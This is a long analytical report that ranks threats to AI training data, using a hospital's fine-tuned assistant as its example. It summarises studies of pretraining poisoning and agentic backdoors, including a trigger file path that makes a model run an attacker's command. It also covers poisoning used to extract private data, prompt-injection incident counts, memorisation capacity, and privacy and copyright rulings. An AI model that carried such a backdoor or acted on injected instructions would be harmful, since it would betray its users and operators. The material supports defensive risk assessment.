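An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training data also has to get them past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would get through. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public web archive. When they replaced these with poisoned text, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the quality filters. The chance for a page picked at random is the product of the three:

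0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data, which the team considers feasible with automated posting. However, they worked with saved copies of pages and one set of filters, so defences against automated posting on live sites could lower the rate. The poisoned comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents in the 2025 experiment, so 250 comments might not be enough.

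Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary training as an assistant then removed most of the effect, and the figures became 54.0% and 51.3%.

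A backdoor proved more durable in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the models' initial training data, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make a model run a command chosen by the attacker when it saw the trigger, an ordinary-looking kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, while the smallest, with 600 million, did so for 13.1%. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

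The results may differ because a preference for Boeing affects ordinary answers, which later training can change. If a trigger never appears in the clean examples, that training has no triggered responses to correct.

Hu and colleagues answer two questions that the 2025 experiment left open. They show that, at least in small models, a backdoor can cause dangerous behaviour and can survive later training. But they used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the 2025 experiment. With a different and weaker trigger, reducing the number from 500,000 to 2,500 cut the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4% in single runs. Dangerous behaviour may therefore require far more poisoned documents than gibberish does.

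*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) argues that developers would do better to stop data poisoning before training, because removing a backdoor afterwards is an unsolved problem. It proposes rewriting training text to neutralise any attack in it. Rewriting may work better against gibberish than against plausible lies. When Graf and colleagues tested it, it removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims.

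### The May 2025 government guidance

*AI Data Security* deals mostly with integrity. The three risk areas it examines are the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Data drift happens without an attacker, when the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. For example, the hospital's laboratory might start reporting a blood test in different units, and the assistant might misread the results.

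The guidance does not include disclosure among its three areas. It covers encryption, access controls and differential privacy among its general practices, and mentions model inversion briefly under maliciously modified data. OWASP's list of 21 data security risks has nearly the opposite emphasis.

The difference probably reflects the intended readers. CISA's announcement of 22 May, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends the guidance to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, for whom a wrong output could be worse than a leaked record. But the guidance doesn't rank its three areas against disclosure, so its emphasis is weak evidence that tampering is the greater threat.

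Some of its advice also looks doubtful. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that a hundredfold increase in clean data did little to stop a backdoor in fine-tuning. It also advises that a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely to mean an attack and a gradual change more likely to mean drift, but a backdoor would cause neither until someone used the trigger.

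### When poisoned data causes a leak

Poisoning can also cause data loss, because some attackers tamper with training data to learn other people's secrets. A privacy officer who accepts the preceding argument could still reasonably leave poisoning to the hospital's clinical safety team as a separate subject, but that division overlooks these attacks.

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022), an early demonstration now mainly of historical interest, used poisoning to strengthen membership inference against a small image classifier. The attack added eight copies of a chosen image, all with the same wrong label, to the training data. The copies taught the model to expect that label, so the correctly labelled original, if it was also in the data, had an unusually large effect. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members the attack identified rose from 7% to 59%.

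The researchers also hid six-digit numbers in the training text of a small language model. Finding a number took a median of 9,018 guesses without poisoning and 230 with it. But the attacker had to know the image in the image experiment and some of the text before the number in this one. In the strongest version of the text attack, the attacker could choose that text.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, removed much of this advantage. Their attacker knows only the general subject of the training data, contributes some examples like any other user, and later sees only the model's written answers. In one model, the attacker could recover 2.38% of other contributors' mathematics questions almost word for word without poisoning, and 8.84% after adding 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 genuine ones. Even the best filter they tried missed most of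 the poisoned examples. The data contained questions rather than personal records, so the result applies most directly to proprietary data such as expert-written tasks.

Results for personal details are more dramatic but less realistic. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues planted 100 invented secrets, such as social security numbers, in the training data of models with up to 13 billion weights. In the largest model, poisoning made 98 of the secrets more likely than not to appear in a single try, compared with none before poisoning. This took 100 poisoned examples for each secret and 20 passes through the data.

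Al Mamun and colleagues also say that a variant of their attack gets around differential privacy, but their evidence is weak. The variant ranked the true secret first only when the noise was so low that ε was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. With ε = 10, the secret was in the top 100 candidates but not the top 50. Differential privacy's guarantee also applies to every possible dataset, including a poisoned one.

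The supplier of a model can tamper with it for the same purpose. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets a model's publisher recover the queries other people later used to fine-tune it. If the hospital trained such a model on its own data, it would expose that data even if nobody broke into the letter store, though the publisher would still need a way to query the hospital's assistant.

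These experiments justify counting poisoning as a disclosure threat when the attacker can both influence training and query the finished model, but they don't justify ranking it first on those grounds. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker recovered less than a tenth of the questions, while someone who broke into the data store could copy them all. The argument for ranking poisoning first has to rest on the harm from corrupted decisions. That argument is strongest for a model that trains on outsiders' data and acts without anyone checking its output, and weaker for a hospital that uses its own letters and has doctors read every draft.

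### Provenance records and signed datasets

Provenance records show where data came from and who has changed it, usually by means of hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. A digital signature ties the code to the person or organisation that vouches for the file. The May 2025 guidance recommends signing the original data, having each person who revises it sign the new version, and checking the signatures before every training run.

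*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an efficient way to do this for a whole dataset. Software hashes each record with its label, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. If anyone changes a label, the final hash changes and training stops. Checking a single record against the final hash takes about 20 hashes in a dataset of a million. A signed record can also cover the training itself. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists dataset versions, code and settings among the details a developer could bind to the finished model.

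A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the data since it was signed, but the data may still be wrong. If the hospital's contractor marks a diagnosis wrongly and signs the result, the letter will pass every check, though the signature will help investigators find out who did it. A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings that come with them, which an attacker can then alter.

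Hashes are also a poor way to search for known poisoned data because they match only exact copies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that a small change in wording gives a completely different hash, even if the meaning stays the same.

Many datasets lack the records such checks need. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites a review that found missing or ambiguous information about the origins of widely used datasets. *TAIBOM* (2025) adds that model cards, the summaries developers publish with their models, don't track dataset versions well enough to trace poisoning.

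Text gathered from across the web is even harder to check, because there may be no trusted original to compare it with. The hospital can't sign the web pages used to train its supplier's model, as it can its own letters. The guidance advises asking the supplier to certify that its training data contained nothing known to be compromised, but this would not cover a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

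## Whether to rank by expert opinion, recorded incidents or cost

People who rank different threats first are often measuring different things. Security leaders point to how often ordinary leaks happen, while model developers point to how much a single theft of their weights would cost. Researchers who worry about memorisation and poisoning rely mostly on experiments, because they have few real attacks to count. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to choose one of these measures or combine them.

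### How OWASP combined a vote with incidents

OWASP combined expert opinion with recorded incidents to rank risks in the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out. The 2026 edition was the first for which the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

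The method had four steps:

1. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases, which list security flaws in software, and from a database of harms involving AI.
2. Automated classifiers read the records and found that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort into categories.
3. Hundreds of practitioners gave their views on which risks mattered most.
4. The project combined the two results, giving the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

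The project's leaders gave incidents a low weight so that one unusual year couldn't override the practitioners' judgement. According to ReversingLabs, they thought a weight of one quarter was enough to change a risk's rank when the vote and the incidents differed widely.

To see how far a quarter can move a risk, suppose each risk has a score out of 100 from the vote, V, and another from the incidents, R. The combined score is:

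0.75V + 0.25R

The scores in the table are invented but follow the general pattern OWASP found. Improper output handling means passing a model's answer to another program without checking it.

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Poisoning | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Misinformation | 25 | 90 | 41.25 |
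| Improper output handling | 45 | 25 | 40 |

If the threats were ranked by incidents alone, misinformation would come first and prompt injection last. In the combined ranking, prompt injection stays first and misinformation moves above only improper output handling. But prompt injection's lead depends heavily on the weights. Disclosure would come first if incidents counted for 28% instead of 25%, and at 50% misinformation would also rank above prompt injection.

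OWASP can't have simply averaged the ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten on incidents, so its average rank would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If disclosure was second on both, its average would be 2, putting it ahead of prompt injection. OWASP therefore probably used scores, which reflect the size of each risk's lead, or made a further adjustment.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' opinions and the recorded incidents matched closely on disclosure. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* gives disclosure as the closest match in one place and excessive agency in another. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, also chooses excessive agency in OWASP's announcement (2026).

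The match on disclosure is good evidence that data leaks from AI applications are common, but it doesn't show how much of the leaked data was training data. Such a broad category will also tend to get many votes and include many incidents. The vote and the incidents aren't fully independent, since practitioners read about the same breaches that end up in the databases.

The count also depends on what the databases treat as one incident. The tampered versions of LiteLLM may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations, but a vulnerability database could record all those exposures as a single entry. If a doctor pastes a patient's history into a public chatbot, the leak may not be recorded at all, because no software has malfunctioned. Model theft isn't counted separately, since OWASP groups model copying with excessive usage bills under "unbounded consumption".

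The vote may have its own biases. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind when reading Wilson's commentary on the list.

### Why prompt injection has few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". It argues, in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that "Teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks are recorded in a public database.

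Incident counts could understate the threat from prompt injection if defences stop most attempts. Suppose two kinds of attack each cause ten incidents a year, one from 10,000 attempts and the other from 100. If companies stopped defending themselves, the first kind could do a hundred times as much damage as the second. To find out whether prompt injection is like the first kind, OWASP would need to know how many attempts the defences stopped, or whether companies with weak defences suffered more incidents, and it can't learn either from a collection of successful attacks.

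There are two reasons to doubt that better defenses explain the low count of prompt injection incidents. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, which rank first in most of the recent polls, yet disclosure has plenty of recorded incidents. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their prompt injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better detection can't explain the low count.

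Limits on what a model can do after an attack are a more convincing reason. If the hospital's assistant can't send email, the white text in a referral letter may fool it without causing anything worth reporting. OWASP recommends designing systems this way, on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model. But a company that already has such limits has less reason to put prompt injection first when deciding what to fix next. OWASP's argument works better as a reason to keep paying for existing defences.

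The count may also be low because of how people label incidents. When hidden instructions make an assistant leak a patient list, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under disclosure. The hospital might not even discover the instructions if it investigates the leak without rereading the referral letter. Prompt injection ranks first almost entirely because of the vote, and the low count is weak evidence about how dangerous it is, since these explanations and OWASP's could all be partly right.

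Misinformation had the widest gap in the other direction, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incidents. It rose from ninth to seventh in the final list. OWASP uses the term for wrong or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a decision. Advait Patel, who created the security tool OWASP DockSec, told ReversingLabs that such errors turn up often because a wrong answer can now go straight into other software.

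Misinformation isn't usually a threat to training data, so most of these incidents don't belong in a ranking of such threats. But some could be hidden cases of poisoning. If letters planted in the training data led a model to give a wrong dose, the incident would count as misinformation unless somebody examined the data.

### What practitioners had seen

Grosse and colleagues asked their 139 participants about incidents as well as opinions, which makes it possible to compare the two in one group of people. Twenty-four participants (17.3%) had seen a circumvention, the questionnaire's term for someone getting around an AI-based system or workflow. Grosse and colleagues sorted their descriptions as follows:

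- Nine were blank or too vague to classify, such as "brute force attacks".
- Six described data breaches.
- Five described attacks on machine learning, of which three were evasion and two were poisoning.
- Four described other security problems, such as outsiders using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Some of the five reported attacks may not have been deliberate. In two, self-driving vehicles misread images, and the participants who described them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One of the two poisoning reports gave few details. In the other, a partner firm's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged it.

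Participants in Grosse and colleagues' study rated poisoning as the most relevant attack, but three times as many had seen a data breach as had seen poisoning. One participant described the breach as "acquiring the data for training AI systems", which sounds like a theft of training data. The researchers assumed that the breaches didn't involve attacks on machine learning, though they couldn't be certain.

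These numbers are too small to support a ranking of their own, and the nine unclear replies could change the order. They also count people rather than incidents. Eight participants had each seen more than four circumventions, so the 24 participants together had seen at least 70. The survey doesn't describe most of these.

Participants who had seen a circumvention did not rate any of the attacks significantly higher or lower than other participants did. Only 24 people had seen one, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the ratings seem to have come mostly from something other than direct experience, such as training in attacks on machine learning, which was associated with higher ratings. An expert vote may therefore reflect less first-hand evidence than the number of voters suggests.

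No participant clearly described membership inference or model stealing. The survey dates from 2022, before many companies had customer-facing language models, but even a new survey might not find many cases.

### Attacks that leave little trace

Copying the hospital's letter store may leave records of an unusual login and a large data transfer. In a membership inference or extraction attack, each query may look like ordinary use. If the assistant returns token probabilities, an insurer that has trained comparison models elsewhere might need to submit the applicant's letter only once.

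Records therefore contain too large a share of the incidents that are easy to notice. This is called detection bias. The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share reported

Suppose companies suffer 100 file thefts and 1,000 extraction attacks in a year. They detect 60% of the thefts and 1% of the extraction attacks, and report half of what they detect. A database of reported incidents will contain 30 thefts and 5 extraction attacks, even though extraction attacks were ten times as common.

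Detection bias can also leave a survey with no reports of an attack. Suppose 10% of the survey's participants worked for organisations that had suffered membership inference, and each of those participants had a 2% chance of knowing about it. The chance that a given participant would report an attack is then 0.2%, and the chance that none of the 139 would is 0.998^139, or about 76%. We would therefore expect the absence of reports if membership inference were fairly common but hard to detect.

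An absence of recorded membership inference attacks could mean that they go undetected or that nobody has tried them. Detection bias is a reason to doubt low counts, but it is not evidence that hidden attacks are frequent. An attacker who wants a patient's letter may still find it easier to steal a password, as the security leaders argue.

Attacks through queries can sometimes be detected. Anthropic and OpenAI detected distillation campaigns by comparing thousands of accounts, and one of Grosse and colleagues' participants had noticed users testing which comments would trigger a spam filter and sharing what they learned. Attacks are easiest to detect when they take many requests. A hospital that stores prompts could look for someone submitting the opening of the same letter 299 times, but storing them gives intruders more to steal.

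Reporting rules can also affect incident counts. Privacy laws in many countries require organisations to disclose breaches of personal data, but a developer that loses expert-written training tasks may not have to disclose the loss publicly. Constantin describes a European rule that took effect on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers now have 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, and 72 hours to provide a fuller report. The rule covers products, not how customers deploy AI agents. If these reports reach public databases, counts of software flaws could rise without any change in how often staff or models leak data.

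### IBM's figures for cost

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) measures threats by their financial cost. IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. The average breach cost $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before. About one in five of the organisations reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for their AI systems.

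The most common causes of the AI incidents were ordinary security weaknesses. Compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and mistakes in setting up cloud services each accounted for 27%. But the costliest type of incident was model inversion, at an average of $6.07 million. Someone could therefore use this study to support either the security leaders or the privacy researchers.

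Both results can be true, because they describe different stages of an incident. An intruder could enter through a compromised plug-in and then use inversion on the model behind it. Better control of plug-ins might prevent the expensive incident as well as many cheaper ones.

IBM's summary doesn't give enough support for the $6.07 million average. It omits the number of incidents averaged and who classified them as model inversion. One-fifth of 602 organisations is about 120, and model inversion was only one of several types of attack they could have suffered, so the average is probably based on far fewer than 120 cases.

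With so few cases, one large breach could produce the whole difference. Suppose there were 12 cases of model inversion, and one of them cost $18 million. For all 12 to average $6.07 million, the other 11 would have to average $4.99 million, which is the same as the average breach in the study.

The classification matters because model inversion is hard to detect and writers use the term for different attacks. IBM links the high cost to the difficulty of protecting "training data and sensitive information", which would also describe many ordinary leaks. If organisations applied the label to any leak through a model, the average cost would be a poor measure of the cost of inversion itself.

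Even correctly labelled cases could overstate the average cost of an inversion attack. Organisations are more likely to discover an attack that causes serious harm, so the less costly cases may be missing. Organisations with models worth attacking may also be larger than others, and their breaches might have cost more whatever the attacker did.

Every organisation in the study's sample had suffered a breach, so the one-in-five figure isn't the chance that a typical company's AI will be attacked. The 92% would be stronger evidence for access controls if we knew how many organisations without an AI incident also lacked them. IBM also sells products for securing AI and data, and recommends such measures alongside the findings.

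Cost per incident alone is a poor way to rank threats. Model inversion costs the most per incident, but if there were 12 cases, they would cost about $73 million in total, or about 2.4% of the roughly $3 billion cost of all 602 breaches.

### Expected loss for four organisations

Expected loss takes both frequency and cost into account:

expected loss = likelihood × cost

A threat with a 10% annual chance of causing a $5 million loss has an expected loss of $500,000 a year. By this measure, the gap between IBM's two averages matters less than it seems to, because the likelihoods of two threats can easily differ by a factor of ten or more. Model inversion, at $6.07 million, would have a higher expected loss than an average breach, at $4.99 million, only if it were at least 82% as likely.

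The table compares four kinds of organisation, using only invented figures. Each entry is the yearly likelihood of an incident multiplied by the cost of one incident. "Leaks and break-ins" excludes theft of a weight file, which is counted under model theft.

| Threat | Firm that rents a model | Hospital that fine-tunes on records | Data supplier | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and break-ins | 20% × $2 million = $400,000 | 10% × $5 million = $500,000 | 10% × $40 million = $4 million | 10% × $50 million = $5 million |
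| Disclosure by the model | 0.5% × $1 million = $5,000 | 4% × $3 million = $120,000 | 5% × $2 million = $100,000 | 20% × $10 million = $2 million |
| Model theft | 1% × $100,000 = $1,000 | 1% × $2 million = $20,000 | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 | 2% × $1 billion = $20 million |
| Poisoning | 1% × $1 million = $10,000 | 1% × $10 million = $100,000 | 3% × $20 million = $600,000 | 1% × $300 million = $3 million |

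For the model developer, model theft ranks first, and leaks and break-ins rank second. Leaks and break-ins rank first for the other three. Disclosure by the model ranks second for the hospital, and poisoning ranks second for the remaining two.

The firm that rents a model risks little beyond the data its staff type into it or connect to it. A break-in is a much greater threat to the data supplier, because a single one could drive away several customers. Poisoning is also a concern, since a dishonest labeller could spoil the product the supplier sells. Disclosure and model theft affect the supplier only indirectly, when a customer's model repeats its tasks or a rival copies the skills those tasks taught.

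Some of these rankings could stay the same even if the figures contain large errors. At the firm that rents a model, leaks have 40 times the expected loss of poisoning, so even a tenfold error wouldn't change their order. At the hospital, the likelihood of disclosure by the model would have to rise from 4% to nearly 17% for its expected loss to match that of leaks and break-ins. The order of disclosure and poisoning there is much less certain, because their expected losses differ by only $20,000.

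The model developer's ranking is also sensitive to the estimated chance of model theft. If that chance were 0.4% a year instead of 2%, the expected loss from theft would fall to $4 million, below that of leaks and break-ins. RAND counted at most two irreversible leaks of leading models, far too few to tell a 2% chance from a 0.4% chance. The developer would have to rely on expert opinion, so using expected loss doesn't remove the need for a vote like OWASP's, but it does let people see which estimate they disagree about.

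The ranking can also depend on whose losses are counted. IBM says higher costs for detection, escalation and lost business raised the cost of a breach, and those costs fall on the organisation. A patient whose HIV diagnosis becomes known, or who receives a dangerous dose, may suffer harm that never appears in the hospital's accounts. If counting injuries to patients raised the cost of data poisoning from $10 million to more than $50 million, poisoning would rank first.

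Expected loss can also be the same for a frequent small loss and a rare disaster. A 50% chance of losing $200,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $100 million both have an expected loss of $100,000. The hospital could pay for the smaller loss out of its budget, but the larger one might force it to close. An organisation that couldn't survive a particular loss has good reason to rank that threat higher than it would by expected loss alone.

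The threat with the largest expected loss isn't always the best one to spend money on first. Suppose a new access system would cost the hospital $300,000 a year and halve its risk from leaks and break-ins, saving only $250,000 a year. Removing phone numbers and addresses from the letters might cost $20,000 a year and halve the risk of disclosure by the model, saving $60,000. The hospital should remove these details first, even though leaks and break-ins remain its greatest threat.

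## Whether a trained model contains its training data

The expected-loss table lists a stolen weight file as model theft and a stolen set of letters as a leak or break-in, which is correct only if the two losses are separate. If the weights of the hospital's fine-tuned model contain patients' letters, someone who steals the file gets both, and the hospital has a data breach even though nobody accessed the stored letters. With the table's invented figures, a theft could cost up to $7 million instead of $2 million. Publishing the model would also disclose the letters, and deleting the original files would leave the letters in every copy of the weights.

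If the model's weights don't contain the discharge letters it was trained on, someone who steals the model gets a tool for drafting such letters but no information about any patient. The hospital suffers a commercial loss, and once it deletes the old letters, no copy remains in the model.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, treat memorisation as a kind of compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, software can use the model to store that text in about −log₂ p bits. A model has memorised a text to the extent that it needs fewer bits than a reference model that captures only general patterns:

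bits memorised = log₂(p in the trained model / p in the reference model)

The hospital could use as the reference the model it originally downloaded. That model gives a patient's correct ten-digit phone number a probability p of about 1 in 10 billion, so the number takes 33 bits to store. If the fine-tuned model gives the same number a 50% probability after the patient's name, storing it takes 1 bit. The fine-tuned weights therefore hold about 32 bits about that phone number.

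To find the most a model can memorise, the team trained small models (100,000 to 20 million weights) on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. As the team added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

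For a model with 8 billion weights, this gives:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes each, these take up:

15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

The text is nearly 17,000 times as large as the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues give a lower figure for the text's size, about 7 terabytes, which is still more than 1,900 times the capacity.

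The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 from earlier work, and an experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8. Applying any of these figures to a model with 8 billion weights also means extrapolating from much smaller models. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the whole file is only 16 gigabytes and couldn't hold 7 terabytes of text, however efficiently training used the space.

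A model this size therefore can't store everything it was trained on, but it can store individual records in full. A novel takes up about half a megabyte, so 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 7,000 of them even without compression. Repeated text takes up more of this capacity than other text.

Morris and colleagues trained models on real text with all duplicates removed. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. When the training set was very large, the models completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training set.

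Fine-tuning is closer to the second case. Suppose the hospital has 200,000 letters of 2,000 characters each, or 400 megabytes in total. That is about a ninth of the estimated capacity, so the model would have room to memorise all of them. If the hospital used LoRA with 20 million added weights, those weights could hold about 9 megabytes, or 4,500 letters. That is too little for the full set but enough for the dialysis patient's 120 letters. These figures are rough, because the capacity estimate comes from models trained from scratch, and fine-tuning may use space differently.

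### What data protection regulators say

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to information that relates to an identifiable person. In July 2024, a regional German regulator argued that language models store no such information.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) starts with how models process text. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts numbers that represent how such fragments relate, but the weights have no entry for Mia Müller. The Commissioner contrasts these fragments with information that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or their property.

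The Commissioner accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data but doubts that this changes the legal answer, since the output may match by coincidence. The Court of Justice also counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't require disproportionate effort. Attacks on models take expertise, may break German law, and usually require the original training data to check the results. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

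The argument about fragments is too broad, because it would also imply that a compressed file doesn't contain the words "Mia Müller" if they aren't readable in it. In response to a similar comparison with encryption, the Commissioner argues that a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas nothing can restore a model's whole training set. The capacity estimate supports this for large training sets. But a thief who recovers one patient's letter still exposes that patient, even if the other 199,999 are safe.

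The argument about effort is better, but Noor and colleagues have weakened it by recovering phone numbers from fine-tuned models with one try each. An attacker can also check a phone number without the training data.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in response to questions from the Irish regulator. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. It says a regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of obtaining their personal data is insignificant, whether someone extracts it from the weights or the model discloses it, even accidentally, in answer to a query.

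The EDPB leaves regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They may expect less testing of an internal model than of a public one, because fewer people can attack it. But they should also consider direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure. The hospital therefore couldn't call its model anonymous just because an output filter blocks patients' names, since someone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

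In *Language models with and without personal data*, the Swiss law firm VISCHER also says the answer depends on the circumstances. It compares the prompt to a key and asks whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key in a given application. On this view, the same weights might count as personal data for a company whose users ask about named people, but not for one that uses the model only to correct grammar.

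Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation in July 2025 by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. This is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's position. Hamburg also published its paper to stimulate debate, while the EDPB's role is to make regulators apply the law consistently. A hospital in the EU would be wiser to plan around the EDPB's test, partly because it depends on something the hospital can measure.

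Whether a model contains its training data makes less practical difference before a theft than it seems to. Even the Hamburg Commissioner requires a legal basis for fine-tuning on personal data, recommends using as little of it as possible, and advises operators to prevent extraction.

### What the copyright courts decided

In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether models contain copies of their training data, and they appeared to reach opposite answers. Both cases concerned copyright, which protects how an author expresses something but not the facts. A model could therefore breach privacy law by paraphrasing a patient's diagnosis, even without copying a sentence, and may infringe copyright by reciting a pop song that reveals nothing private.

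The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported or dealt in. The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November. In a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European legal information service, the judge found that the model's weights store none of Getty's works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

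The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over lyrics by nine German songwriters. OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and don't store particular training data (The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*). On 11 November, the Regional Court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o and ruled that memorising them was itself an act of reproduction (Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*). It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

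German copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court applied this exception to preparing the training data but not to training the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged that removing data from a trained model is hard, but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement.

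The Munich court had evidence about specific texts. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a finding that the tokens in the memorised lyrics had probabilities "often close to 100%". These probabilities suggest memorisation, although a calibrated test would be stronger evidence.

Critics object to both the evidence and the reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* faults the court for relying on selected screenshots and on prompts that only looked simple. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court treated the possibility of reconstructing a work as a copy. This second objection is serious in copyright law, where the definition of a copy matters. It matters less for privacy, because a patient whose letter can be reconstructed is exposed even if the model's weights don't legally count as a copy.

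Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. Getty received permission to appeal the same month, and the judge who granted it cited possible effects on AI models and software more generally (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case was about to go before the Court of Appeal in 2026. On appeal, Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if no actual copy was made. Getty could therefore win without showing that the weights store any photographs.

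The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon either. Its first case on generative AI concerns a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it refuse to answer the two questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) still concludes that training involves acts of reproduction, but warns that some of its views on training are provisional. The court doesn't have to follow the recommendation, but if it does, its judgment will leave open whether a finished model contains a copy of its training data.

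### If someone steals the hospital's model

If a trained model isn't anonymous, its weight file contains personal data, so stealing the file is fairly clearly a personal data breach under the GDPR. The EDPB's opinion on AI models concerns anonymity and doesn't set out a rule for stolen weights. An organisation must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

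| | If the weights contain patients' data | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Report the theft within 72 hours, unless a risk to patients is unlikely | No report for the weight file alone |
| Patients | Tell them if the risk to them is high | No duty to tell them |
| A patient's request for erasure | May require the hospital to retrain or withdraw the model | Covers the letters and the assistant's inputs and outputs |
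| Deleting the letters after training | Removes one copy | Removes the data |
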